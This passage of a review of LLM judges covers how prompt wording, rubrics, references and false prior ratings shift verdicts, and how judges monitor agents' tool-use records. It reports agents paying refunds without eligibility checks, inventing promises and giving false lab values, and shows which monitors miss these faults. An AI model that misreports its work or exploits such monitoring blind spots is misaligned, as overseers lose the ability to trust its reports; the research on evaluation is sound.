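SAGE tests only invariance, so a judge that declared every pair a tie or always chose the longer answer would get a perfect score of zero. Among the thirteen judges tested, however, the less stable ones also tended to be less accurate. Instability had a rank correlation of 0.80 with errors on LLMBar, a benchmark whose wrong answers are superficially attractive, and 0.89 with errors on RewardBench 2. SAGE is therefore a cheap and useful way to screen ordinary judges (a full run costs less than $7 with an inexpensive model), but a poor target for training one.

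A judge with low position bias can still show such inconsistency, because opposite changes can cancel out, as they did for KC's judge in Swahili. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges on MT-Bench and found the smallest position bias in Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the first answer's win rate was 0.002 away from one half.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

Developers seldom test more than one wording of a judge's prompt. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3 Opus write four rewordings of each of their judge prompts for dialogue, question answering and summaries. Five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, then judged the same texts with the original prompts and all four rewordings. The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

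Running the same prompt five times with almost no randomness in the output gave a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, kappa fell to 0.24 according to the paper's text, or 0.40 according to the average in its main table. Ten freelance annotators working from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. The LLM judges' verdicts on whether an answer follows from the evidence were the steadiest, at 0.69, and their open-ended grades from 1 to 10 were among the least steady, at 0.28.

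Some of the rewordings change the question. For example, "understandable" in one prompt becomes "clear and easy to comprehend" in its variant, but a clumsy response can be understandable without being easy to comprehend. People who compared the prompts rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average. Randomness can also reduce consistency as much as rewording does. At a temperature of 0.7, a common setting, repeating an unchanged prompt gave a kappa of only 0.39.

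The consequences depend on how a developer uses the verdicts. On the three collections with human ratings, the original prompt's correlation with people was within 0.02 of the best variant's. Rewording apparently changed which errors occurred without making them more frequent. Rankings were less stable. When Subasic and colleagues ranked four models by the correctness of their answers to reading questions, 43% of the positions changed between wordings, and one model ranged from first to last. On everyday dialogue, the ranking never changed. Models of similar quality swap places easily, so a ranking's stability depends as much on the gap between their scores as on the prompt.

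This study also bears on RAND's claim about yes-or-no verdicts. Judges that answered yes or no gave identical verdicts under all wordings more often than judges that used a longer scale (32% against 14%), but they agreed less after correction for chance (a kappa of 0.21 against 0.28). This is because yes-or-no answers often match by chance; two judges that each say "yes" at random 90% of the time will agree on 82% of items. In *JudgeSense* (2026), by contrast, rewording the request lowered agreement across 25 judges by 0.181 on the task with an ordered scale and by at most 0.057 on the other three, relative to each judge's agreement with itself. A short scale probably does produce fewer visible changes, but it is still unclear whether it makes the judge more reliable.

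### A rubric can make a judge less sensitive

A 2024 experiment shows that detailed criteria can have drawbacks, even though they seem an obvious way to make a judge's scores more stable. Doddapaneni and colleagues planted errors in GPT-4-Turbo's answers and tried several prompts with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The table shows the percentage of answers whose score did not fall, which should be low for planted errors and high for harmless changes.

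| Prompt | Writing errors | Factual errors | Ignored instructions | Reasoning errors | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with an explanation | 57 | 54 | 57 | 25 | 71 |
| The same with a rubric | 85 | 73 | 80 | 33 | 96 |
| Rubric for one named criterion | 86 | 76 | 77 | 37 | 97 |

The rubric made the judge far more stable under harmless changes, but it also made the judge miss more of every kind of error. It may have missed more errors partly because the rubric prompts allowed only scores from 1 to 3, and losing a third of the range is too large a penalty for a spelling mistake. A scale from 1 to 5 helped slightly.

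Giving the judge the original answer as a reference reduced the misses to 26%, 11%, 49% and 4%, though a miss here is counted differently, as a damaged answer that still got full marks. But harmless rewordings then got full marks only 63% of the time. Llama-3-70B was the extreme case. With a reference, it missed at most 5% of any kind of error but gave full marks to just 13% of the harmless versions, so its low miss rate reflects strict marking rather than skill at detecting errors.

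These models are old, and newer judges may use a rubric better. In SAGE, instability fell by 16% when the judge wrote criteria once per question and reused them for every pair, but SAGE can't measure whether sensitivity changed.

### Telling the judge what someone else thought

Finally, a tester can change the information around the text. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations*, Chaudhary, Gupta and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1 a false rating, attributed to a human expert, of the summary or reply it was judging. The prompt reported the lowest possible score if most of the real experts had scored the text in the upper half of the scale, and the highest otherwise.

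The false rating changed Gemini's scores greatly. On 1,520 news summaries graded from 1 to 5, only 3% of its relevance scores and 5% of its coherence scores stayed the same. For relevance, Krippendorff's alpha between Gemini and three human experts fell from 0.37 to −0.56. A negative value means systematic disagreement.

Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are not robust to perturbation, but they tested only deference to an earlier rating included in the prompt. The summary and the criteria stayed the same, so the result can't show whether Gemini's scores would change if a fact were reversed, or stay the same after a harmless paraphrase. Deference isn't always a fault either, since a human grader who hears that an expert gave the lowest mark might reasonably reconsider. The false rating was also always at one end of the scale, which is the strongest push available. The result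 still gives developers one practical reason to keep earlier ratings out of the judge's prompt.

None of the five LLM judges released in 2026 crossed the threshold for bias when Lukassen and colleagues added a sentence claiming that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse answer. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. Two typed decision models built on that model changed 26 and 27, so a developer who replaces a judge with a cheaper model derived from it needs to repeat the test.

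## Agents: scoring plans and records of tool use

An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by looking up an order, editing a file or issuing a refund. An evaluator could score any plan the agent wrote before starting, the record of every tool call and response, the final reply to the user, and the end state, such as the contents of a database after a refund. It usually receives only some of these, which limits the mistakes it can detect.

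### What the evaluator receives

Suppose a support agent has to confirm that a customer is eligible before it pays a refund. If it skips the check but the customer happens to be eligible, the refund and the reply are both correct, and only the record of tool calls shows the mistake. The agent could also follow every step and then promise a replacement that nobody has ordered. In that case the database is correct and the mistake is in the reply.

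Benchmarks differ in what they score. τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, compares the final database with the correct one. MedAgentBench, whose tasks involve electronic health records, checks the agent's answers and the orders it submits. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, deleted a required laboratory check from 38 correct records of tool use but left the orders unchanged, and MedAgentBench's grader accepted all 38.

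A good score for a plan or a record doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separately scored instructions that language models wrote for agents, the record of the agents' work and the outcome. On a task about counting objects in videos, the instructions that covered the fewest essential points (49%) had the highest success rate, 53%, against 20% for each of the other three ways of generating instructions. On a task about simulating lake temperatures, agents with one set of generated instructions followed the reference procedure slightly more closely than agents with human-written ones (88 against 85 out of 100), but succeeded in only 17% of attempts, compared with 80%. The generated instructions described the right procedure but lacked the code for its hardest part, a search for the best settings.

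Some tests score individual steps. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) freezes an agent's situation just before a likely mistake and scores only its next action. The test is repeatable but can't show whether the agent would have corrected itself later. In *Counsel* (2026), a judge scores each step using only the information the agent had at the time. That suits live monitoring, but the judge can't use a later error message as evidence that an earlier step was wrong.

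However capable a judge is, it can't detect a fault that leaves its input unchanged. Let $\tau$ be the faulty record, $\tau_0$ the clean record it came from, and $V$ the part that the judge receives. The proof takes two lines:

$$V(\tau)=V(\tau_0)\ \Rightarrow\ P(\text{flag}\mid V(\tau))=P(\text{flag}\mid V(\tau_0))$$

$$\text{paired discrimination}=P(\text{flag}\mid V(\tau))-P(\text{flag}\mid V(\tau_0))=0$$

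A judge with some randomness may flag only one of the two records in a single run, but it is equally likely to flag either. This argument applies only when the verdict depends on the input alone, so it does not cover a judge that can query the database itself.

### Seven metrics on damaged plans

A team at Microsoft spent more than two years running LLexus, a system that turns troubleshooting guides into workflows for handling incidents. An engineer reviews each workflow before anyone uses it. When the team changed the language model or a prompt, the system often produced a different workflow, and someone had to decide whether the new one was still safe. Kanda and colleagues built *WorkflowPerturb* to find out which metrics could help with that decision.

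They took 4,973 reference workflows from an older benchmark and had language models make nine altered versions of each, 44,757 in all. The models deleted steps, merged steps or reworded them, at severities of 10%, 30% and 50%. Seven metrics then compared each altered workflow with its reference:

- Chain F1 matches the steps of the two workflows and counts the longest series of matched steps that keeps the reference order. Graph F1 counts matched steps whose links to other matched steps are also the same. Both turn the count into an F1 score.
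- BLEU and BERTScore compare the wording of the steps, as does GLEU, a relative of BLEU that balances precision and recall.
- Kendall's τ, here applied to the steps of a workflow, measures whether they come in the right order.
- A GPT-4o judge grades the workflow from 0 to 5, which the team rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The table gives the average slope of each metric's score between 10% and 50% severity. A score that fell in exact proportion to the deleted or merged steps would have a slope of 1, and rewording should give a slope of 0.

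| Metric | Steps deleted (ideal: 1) | Steps merged (ideal: 1) | Steps reworded (ideal: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.03 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.94 | 1.42 | 0.02 |
| Graph F1 and Chain F1 (same values) | 0.72 | 1.04 | 0.29 |
| GLEU | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| BLEU | 1.23 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| BERTScore | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

BLEU and GLEU fell about as fast when steps were reworded as when steps were merged, so an engineer can't tell from a low score whether anything is wrong. BERTScore reacted more to harmless rewording than to either kind of damage. Kendall's τ and the GPT-4o judge came closest to the ideal pattern, with steep slopes for damage and flat ones for rewording.

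Simple arithmetic predicts most of the deletion results, so they are less informative than they look. When a model deletes steps and leaves the others word for word, every remaining step finds its match. Precision is then 1 and recall is the share of steps that remain, which together determine Chain F1. The number of deleted steps is rounded up, so a six-step workflow (the median length) loses one, two or three steps at the three severity levels, and its Chain F1 is 0.91, 0.80 or 0.67. A five-step workflow gets 0.89, 0.75 or 0.57. The published averages of 0.90, 0.76 and 0.61 lie between the five-step and six-step figures. The rounding also means that "10%" severity removes 17% of a six-step workflow.

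Kendall's τ should stay at 1 under the paper's definition when steps are deleted and the rest keep their order, but it averaged 0.81, 0.61 and 0.44. These values are close to the share of steps that remained, so the program probably penalizes missing steps, which is not part of the definition.

### Why three of the metrics misbehave

Rewording lowers Graph F1 and Chain F1, although it shouldn't, since the steps and their order stay the same. The scores fall because the program matches steps by the similarity of their embeddings. It pairs the steps of the two workflows one to one and discards any pair with a cosine similarity below 0.8. One rewording in the paper changes "find the remote control" to "locate the remote control device". If the similarity of that pair were 0.79, the step would count as missing.

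A failed match can lower F1 more than a real deletion. If one of six steps fails to match, precision, recall and F1 are all 5/6, or 0.83. Deleting the same step gives an F1 of 0.91, because a deletion lowers only recall, while an unmatched step also lowers precision by counting as a wrong addition. Graph F1 fell below 1 for 20%, 42% and 59% of the reworded workflows at the three severities, and to 0.27 in the worst case. Kanda and colleagues didn't try other thresholds. A lower threshold would match more reworded steps, but also more steps that differ in substance.

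BERTScore's average under deletion was 0.81 at 10% severity, 0.68 at 30% and 0.72 at 50%, so the score rose between 30% and 50% even though the damage was worse. The program compares steps by position and stops when the shorter workflow ends. If a six-step workflow loses only its fourth step, the first three pairs are identical, but the program then compares the original fourth step with the fifth and the original fifth with the sixth. If the workflow loses its last three steps, the program returns a perfect score, because it compares three identical pairs and the missing steps never enter the comparison.

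As severity rose, the average number of compared steps fell from 5.5 to 4.1 and then 3.0. Early steps are the least likely to be out of place, so shorter comparisons tend to score higher. At 50% severity, workflows with only one or two compared steps averaged 0.78, while those with six or more averaged 0.58. The problem is how the steps are paired, not the embeddings. Kanda and colleagues chose this pairing deliberately, so that BERTScore would measure wording and the other metrics would cover missing steps, but BERTScore used alone could approve a workflow that stops halfway.

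The GPT-4o judge's average score was 0.64 after mild deletion of steps, 0.36 after moderate deletion and 0.32 after severe deletion. The slope was 1.38 between mild and moderate damage but 0.21 between moderate and severe, and merging produced the same pattern. The grading instructions probably explain this. They assign a 4 for one minor missing step, a 3 for one that is not critical, and a 2 for a workflow that "omits several key steps". In a typical workflow, the three severities remove one, two and three steps. One missing step therefore earns a 3 or a 4, but two and three missing steps both fit the description of a 2, which becomes 0.4 after rescaling. The judge may well have detected the third omission, but the instructions provide no separate grade for it.

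GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was the only judge in the study. Its score for reworded workflows never averaged below 0.98.

### Setting an alarm

An engineer needs a rule for when to stop a new workflow and look at it. Kanda and colleagues recommend a Graph or Chain F1 below 0.75 as the alarm for missing steps, a Kendall's τ below 0.65 for merged steps, and a BLEU or GLEU score below 0.70 for changed descriptions. They derived these thresholds from average scores, then counted how many individual workflows would set off each alarm:

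| Alarm | 30% deleted | 10% merged | 30% merged | 30% reworded | 50% reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph or Chain F1 below 0.75 | 58.4% | 15.0% | 77.9% | 9.8% | 21.5% |
| Kendall's τ below 0.65 | 70.5% | 21.0% | 89.7% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| BLEU or GLEU below 0.70 | 92.2% | 6.5% | 40.5% | 58.8% | 91.8% |

The first alarm misses 41.6% of the workflows that lost 30% of their steps. At 10% deletion, it goes off only 2.9% of the time, as its designers intended, but the one missing step may be essential. One altered workflow that the team inspected by hand still included the instruction to print a shipping label but no longer included the step of sending the package. The first alarm also goes off for about 21% of the workflows in which half the steps were only reworded. The second alarm goes off for 21% of the mildest mergers, which the team meant to let through.

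Workflow length explains many of the misses. A six-step workflow that loses two steps has a Chain F1 of 0.80 and passes, while a seven-step workflow that loses three has a score of 0.73 and fails. An engineer who wants to catch two missing steps needs a threshold that varies with workflow length.

The table also gives a reason to question the recommended pairing of alarms and faults, since the Kendall's τ alarm caught more of the 30% deletions than the F1 alarm did (70.5% against 58.4%) and raised far fewer false alarms on reworded text. The third alarm is designed to go off for changes that the paper counts as harmless. Kanda and colleagues suggest acting on it only if BERTScore also falls. They also advise teams to rerun the test on their own workflows and to use the GPT-4o judge, which costs half a cent to one cent per call, only for unclear cases.

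Nobody executed the altered workflows, so the study doesn't show which score corresponds to an outage. Only 13 of the references have 20 or more steps. The team also didn't test added or reordered steps, wrong dependencies or wrong tool choices.

### A judge that reads the reply and a judge that reads the record

Testing a judge by damaging a good original works for records of tool use as well as for text. KC proposes nine ways to damage a record, including cutting it off halfway, adding useless steps and inserting a call to a tool that does not exist. The judge then chooses between the damaged record and the original. Mohammadi gave judges one record at a time, which is closer to how a company would monitor its agents.

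Mohammadi's test, *trajectory-judge*, uses a simulated support desk with seven tools. A script handles every refund request correctly. Another program changes one step of the script's work and replays the rest, so all the tool responses are genuine. The desk pays refunds even if the agent never checked eligibility, as a real payment system might. The test has 100 clean records and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six faults. The table gives the paired discrimination of three evaluators. Both LLM judges use Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters.

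| Fault | Reply changes? | Rule checker | Judge given request and reply | Judge told to check each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of the refund policy | no | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Asked for the policy of an invented product | no | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Paid without checking eligibility | no | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Paid the wrong amount | no | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Stopped early with a holding message | yes | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
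| Added an invented promise to the reply | yes | 0 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The overall results include a smaller judge, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which also had to check each step:

| Evaluator | Faulty records flagged | Clean records flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 67% | 0% | 0.60 |
| 14B judge, request and reply only | 61% | 33% | 0.16 |
| 14B judge, each step | 86% | 0% | 0.83 |
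| 8B judge, each step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

For the reply-only judge, subtracting the second column from the first gives 0.28, not 0.16. The judge flagged 13 of 17 clean records of full refunds, but none of the 50 in which the agent correctly passed on a request because the return period had expired, the item was not refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Some faults, such as paying the wrong amount, can occur only where a refund is due, so a larger share of the faulty records contained refund replies, which this judge often flagged even in clean records. Paired discrimination removes this effect by comparing each faulty record with its own original.

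This is also how the judge could flag 76% of the wrong payments without being able to detect any. The reply was identical to the clean one, and so was the verdict in all 151 pairs Mohammadi could compare across the four such faults. When he later ran the same model and prompt on a newer version of the serving software, the judge's catch rates on these faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. Paired discrimination was zero both times, but a company that tracked only the catch rate would have concluded that its monitoring had become much worse.

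The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong outcome for the customer and 45% of the others. The higher rate does not show that it detects serious faults, because 55 of its 105 flags on them were on records whose reply had not changed, and a judge that is given only the reply cannot detect a fault in those records.

The 8B judge flagged 397 of the 400 records. Its F1 score for finding faults was still 0.85, because three quarters of the records were faulty and a judge that flags everything is right about those. But it also named the correct step for 222 of the 297 faults it flagged, so its descriptions of the faults contained information that its yes-or-no verdicts did not.

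The rule checker costs almost nothing to run and applies eight rules, such as requiring an eligibility check before any refund. It caught every fault its rules covered but no faults of the other two kinds. Mohammadi later added a ninth rule that required the script's exact order of steps. This rule caught all 50 records in which the agent had looked up the wrong thing and raised no false alarms on the script's own records. But when a real model acted as the agent, it flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original checker accepted, mostly because the model had passed a request to a human more than once.

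### Which part of the advantage comes from the instructions

The two 14B judges differed in both instructions and inputs, so Mohammadi tested each input with each instruction to separate the two effects. For the four faults that don't affect the reply, paired discrimination was about zero whenever the judge received only the reply, even with instructions to check each step. When the judge received the full record, paired discrimination was 0.69 with instructions to judge only the reply and 1.00 with instructions to check each step.

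The full record did not help the judge catch invented promises. The program added one of four sentences to the reply, and the step-checking judge caught the one about a voucher all 8 times but the other three in only 1 of 42 records. In one case the reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription, which no tool response mentioned. The judge checked all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure and declared the record clean with 92% confidence. In at least 11 of its 41 misses, it mentioned the invented content and accepted it. A majority vote over three runs did no better, because in most of the missed cases all three runs missed the promise. A developer should therefore run separate tests of how well a judge checks the reply and how well it checks the steps.

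### Injected faults and real ones

The step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean records, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate reaches 3.6%. Even a rate that low matters because faults are rare in practice. If 5% of an agent's records were faulty and the judge's true false-alarm rate were 3.6%, only 55% of its flags would be correct. At the same fault rate, 9% of the reply-only judge's flags would be correct.

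A better reason for caution is that the step-checking judge's large advantage in the main test disappeared in a small trial with a real agent. Mohammadi had the 14B model handle 60 requests itself. The rule checker found fault with 13 of the runs, all because the agent had stopped too early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of those 13 and 18 of the other 47, a difference of 0.46 between the two rates. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47, a difference of 0.38.

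Thirteen runs are too few to rank the judges, the checker can't detect two of the six faults, and the same model was both agent and judge. Still, the reason for the misses is clear. The injected early stops ended with "I am looking into this and will get back to you", which plainly shows that the work is unfinished. The real agent stopped after looking up the order and wrote a reply that sounded like a solution, and the step-checking judge accepted 7 such runs. An injected fault also breaks one rule at one point in an otherwise perfect record, while a real agent's mistakes tend to lead to others.

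### Larger judges on health records

Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and both are small. In November 2026, Ghafouri repeated the design with six open-weight judges of 8 to 120 billion parameters, including gpt-oss 120B, Qwen3 32B and MedGemma 27B, a model trained for medicine. The agents' tasks came from MedAgentBench. Ghafouri started from 193 correct records and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as a dose ten times too high, an order for the wrong patient or a false laboratory value in the answer. The table gives the results when the judges had to check each step:

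| The judge receives | Paired discrimination, final answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, final answer changed | Correct records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The above and the tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The above and the system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The above and the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

In the first row, the judges could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged, as the proof for identical inputs requires, but they also failed to detect errors that changed it. A judge without access to the patient's data cannot tell a false potassium value from a true one. A judge can detect a fault only if the fault changes the judge's input and that input also contains something that contradicts the fault.

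The system's responses provide that evidence, and they affected false alarms the most. Judges that received only the tool calls flagged 39% of correct records, perhaps because they could not tell whether an order was justified. Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve results overall, and it lowered the detection of misreported values by 0.18, possibly because the reasoning repeats the false value with confidence. Developers who include an agent's reasoning in the judge's prompt should test whether it helps.

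Medical training didn't help either. MedGemma did worse than Gemma 3 27B, the general-purpose model of the same size, and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. However, the test contains only 12 errors of the highest severity, and no clinician reviewed the severity levels. Most of the medication orders came from scripted records because real agents produced too few correct orders.

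Together, the LLM judges and a rule checker with access to the full health record caught 97% of the errors. Ghafouri's strict checker covers patient identity, required laboratory checks, doses and reported values, which are nearly the same categories as the injected errors. The share caught would probably be lower at a hospital whose agents make other kinds of mistakes.

Neither study included the strongest proprietary models. RAND's test on AgentHarm did include proprietary judges, but it used only sixteen records of each kind. It is therefore unknown how much the best current judges gain from reading the full record. They too cannot detect faults that are absent from their input.

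### Repeat runs and reordered prompts

Benchmarks that use an LLM judge to score agents sometimes publish checks of the judge itself. *MIRAGE-Bench*, from July 2025, tests whether an agent invents things, for example by clicking a button that doesn't exist. Its judge, o4-mini, gives 0 for an invented action, 2 for a faithful one and 1 for anything in between. The team checked it on 160 actions:

| Comparison | Same score | Same score where the reference score was 0 |
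|---|---|---|
| o4-mini and human annotators | 75.6% | 78.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human annotators | 76.9% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and human annotators | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| o4-mini at temperature 1 and at temperature 0, two runs | 84.9%, 81.9% | 84.5%, 83.1% |
| o4-mini with reordered prompts and with the original, two versions | 87.5%, 77.5% | 95.0%, 85.0% |

The second reordered prompt, which changed only the order of the parts and the level of the headings, changed the judge's scores for 36 of the 160 actions, more than raising the temperature from 0 to 1 did. The paper still calls the judge stable and largely robust to prompt format. It does not report rerunning the same prompt at temperature 0, so some of the 36 changes may be ordinary noise.

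The last column gives only catch rates. To interpret Claude's 89.5%, a reader would need to know how often Claude gave a 0 to actions that people scored 1 or 2. The judge's errors matter more when agents have similar scores. A judge that disagreed with people on about a quarter of the sample found that GPT-4o invented things in 33.9% of situations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 30.8%. That ranking is reliable only if the judge makes the same errors equally often for both agents, which the paper doesn't test.

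*SkillLearnBench* had GPT-5-mini score the same generated instructions twice on three of its tasks. The rank correlation between the two runs was 0.76 for whether an agent could carry out the instructions and 0.61 for their safety. The lower correlation for safety is probably less worrying because nearly all the instructions were safe, so their scores were bunched near the top and tiny changes could reorder them. The average difference between runs was 0.10 for safety, compared with 0.34 for the other criterion. The team did not publish repeat scores for the agents' records.

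The agent is also a source of noise. *SkillLearnBench* ran the same agent three times on one example of each task, with each of four methods of generating instructions. The standard deviation of the agent's success rate was between 13 and 17 percentage points, depending on the method, while the methods' average success rates ranged only from 26% to 30%. One run therefore could not reliably rank the methods, even with a perfectly consistent evaluator.

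## Making a judge's score steadier: references, smaller questions and panels

Averaging a judge's scores over several runs reduces random variation between runs, but it doesn't correct an error the judge makes every time. To deal with such errors, developers give the judge a reference answer, split its decision into smaller questions, or combine the verdicts of several judges.

### Giving the judge a reference answer

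*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) treats grading without a reference as a process in which the judge solves the question itself and checks whether its answer agrees with the one being graded. This model applies only to questions with a single correct answer. It implies that a judge will accept a wrong answer if the judge would have made the same mistake.

*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) measured each judge model's knowledge of the task in three languages, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared. Without a reference, the judges accepted too many wrong answers. Adding one flipped 85% of the verdicts in the setting where it had the largest effect. On a subset with human annotations, the changes generally agreed with people's judgments.

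Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured the effect on 4,530 answers to 755 questions about solar cells. A typical question asks for the median efficiency of a group of devices. A program computed the correct answers from 45,441 device records, and only 20.4% of the 4,530 answers were right. The last column gives Cohen's kappa with the correct verdicts, where 0 is chance level.

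| Judge and what it receives | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Share accepted (should be 20.4%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, reference | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, retrieved passages | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, question and answer only | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B, reference | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% | 0.67 |
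| Qwen3-14B, retrieved passages | 30.1% | 40.9% | 36.0% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-14B, question and answer only | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% | 0.09 |

With the reference, the judge mostly has to compare two values, which is much easier. The retrieved passages hardly helped Claude, because eight passages can't establish a median over hundreds of papers. In the second row, the share of accepted answers is almost exactly right, but only because wrongly accepted answers offset the third of correct answers that Claude rejected. Without a reference, Qwen3-14B also ranked the worst of the six systems first. That system answered from memory and was right 4.2% of the time.

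Good references are expensive. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with answers, each of which took about an hour to write, clean and check. A judge can write its own references more cheaply, but these fail on the questions where a reference matters most. On questions GPT-4o could not answer, its kappa with the experts fell from 0.86 to 0.16 when its own answers served as references. Krumdick and colleagues also checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, and found 15 of them wrong or badly reasoned. Human references may still be worth the money, since developers can reuse them for every system they test. The small Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better with human references than GPT-4o could without them.

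### Tasks with many good answers

A reference can make a judge worse if it is only one of many acceptable answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for errors in news summaries and answers to factual questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of correct items it does not flag, so 0.5 is chance level.

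| The judge also receives | News summaries: balanced accuracy | News summaries: correct sentences flagged | Factual questions: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.565 | 80% | 0.645 |
| A reference | 0.552 | 85% | 0.919 |
| The source | 0.769 | 31% | 0.852 |
| The source and a reference | 0.618 | 70% | 0.903 |

The reference was more useful than the source on factual questions, but on summaries it didn't help by itself, and adding it to the source removed about three quarters of the source's benefit. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge treats a true sentence as unsupported when the reference summary leaves that fact out. The summary result comes from one dataset and one judge, though repeat runs gave nearly the same figures. A plain-language summary of a drug trial can also be written well in many ways, so a judge checking its facts should probably get the trial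 report without a reference summary.

A judge may not need the whole source text to find errors. On answers written from retrieved passages, the judge found 91% of the errors when given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source, compared with 93% when given the full text. False complaints rose slightly, from 3.4 to 3.7 per error-free answer. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint lowered them to 2.9.

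References can be incomplete for factual questions too. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge given only reference answers wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers. It wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references did not list every correct answer. A developer can therefore usually trust a match with the reference and have people check the mismatches.

### When the reference is wrong

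A reference may also be false or belong to another question. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) asked judges whether a reference supported an answer fully, partly or not at all. When Zhang swapped in a reference from another example, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 changed 34% to 50% of their verdicts on 50 answers from ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose references cover several readings. They changed at most 5% of their verdicts on 40 answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

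A judge that followed its instructions should have changed even more verdicts on ASQA, although the figure looks like instability. Every ASQA answer in the test matched its own reference at least partly, and a reference for a different question would support none of them, so nearly all the verdicts should have changed. On TruthfulQA, about half should have changed, because half of the answers matched their references.

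A fault in the test would fit the numbers better than the judges noticing the mismatch and using their own knowledge. When Zhang removed the reference altogether, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from at least 95% to between 55% and 75%, so judges relying on their own knowledge should have changed far more than 5% of their verdicts. Each question has two answers in the data, one copied from the reference and one that is worse. If the program took the substitute from the next row, the copied answers would have kept their correct reference. About half of the ASQA verdicts would then change, but almost none of the TruthfulQA verdicts would, because the worse answer there is a misconception that neither reference supports. This is a guess, since the paper says only that the substitute came from another example, but checking the code would settle it.

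Researchers disagree about what a judge should do with a wrong reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct names and terms in references with wrong ones and counted a judge as failing if it did not follow the new reference. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy by this standard fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. In most failures, the judge rejected an answer that matched the substituted reference. The drop almost disappeared when the substitute was the judge's own mistaken belief. Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable models have the same weakness, but their results show this only when capability is measured by model size. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points, and a version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering lost 14 points on the science questions, compared with 49 for the ordinary version.

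*Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) uses the opposite rule. Its judges listen to a recording, and they fail if they repeat a wrong label from the prompt. Each rule suits its task, because an audio judge can check the label against the recording, while a judge of customer-service answers has nothing to check a company's new refund policy against. The customer-service judge should apply the new policy even if its training data contained the old one.

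Developers have to decide whether the reference defines the correct answer or is only evidence for it, and they should state which in the prompt. If people wrote the references in a hurry, a separate verdict for "the reference does not fit the question" would let the judge report a mismatch that a grade alone would not show.

### Splitting the verdict into smaller claims

Instead of one overall verdict, a judge can list the separate claims in a text and check each one, as FActScore does. Zhang compared four prompts, each on 400 answers per dataset. One used a rubric with no splitting, and the others had the judge split the answer, the reference or both. These are the results on ASQA:

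| What the judge splits | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Tokens per call, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (rubric) | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% | 410 |
| The answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% | 475 |
| The reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% | 526 |
| Both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% | 701 |

Splitting the answer into claims made every judge worse, because a judge that checks only those claims can miss what the answer leaves out. In one example, the question is when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gives 28 July 1923 for the bridge and 26 October 1928 for its arch, while the answer gives only the first date. Splitting the answer yields one claim, which the judge confirms, so it returns "supported". If the judge splits the reference instead, it finds that the second date is missing and returns "partially supported".

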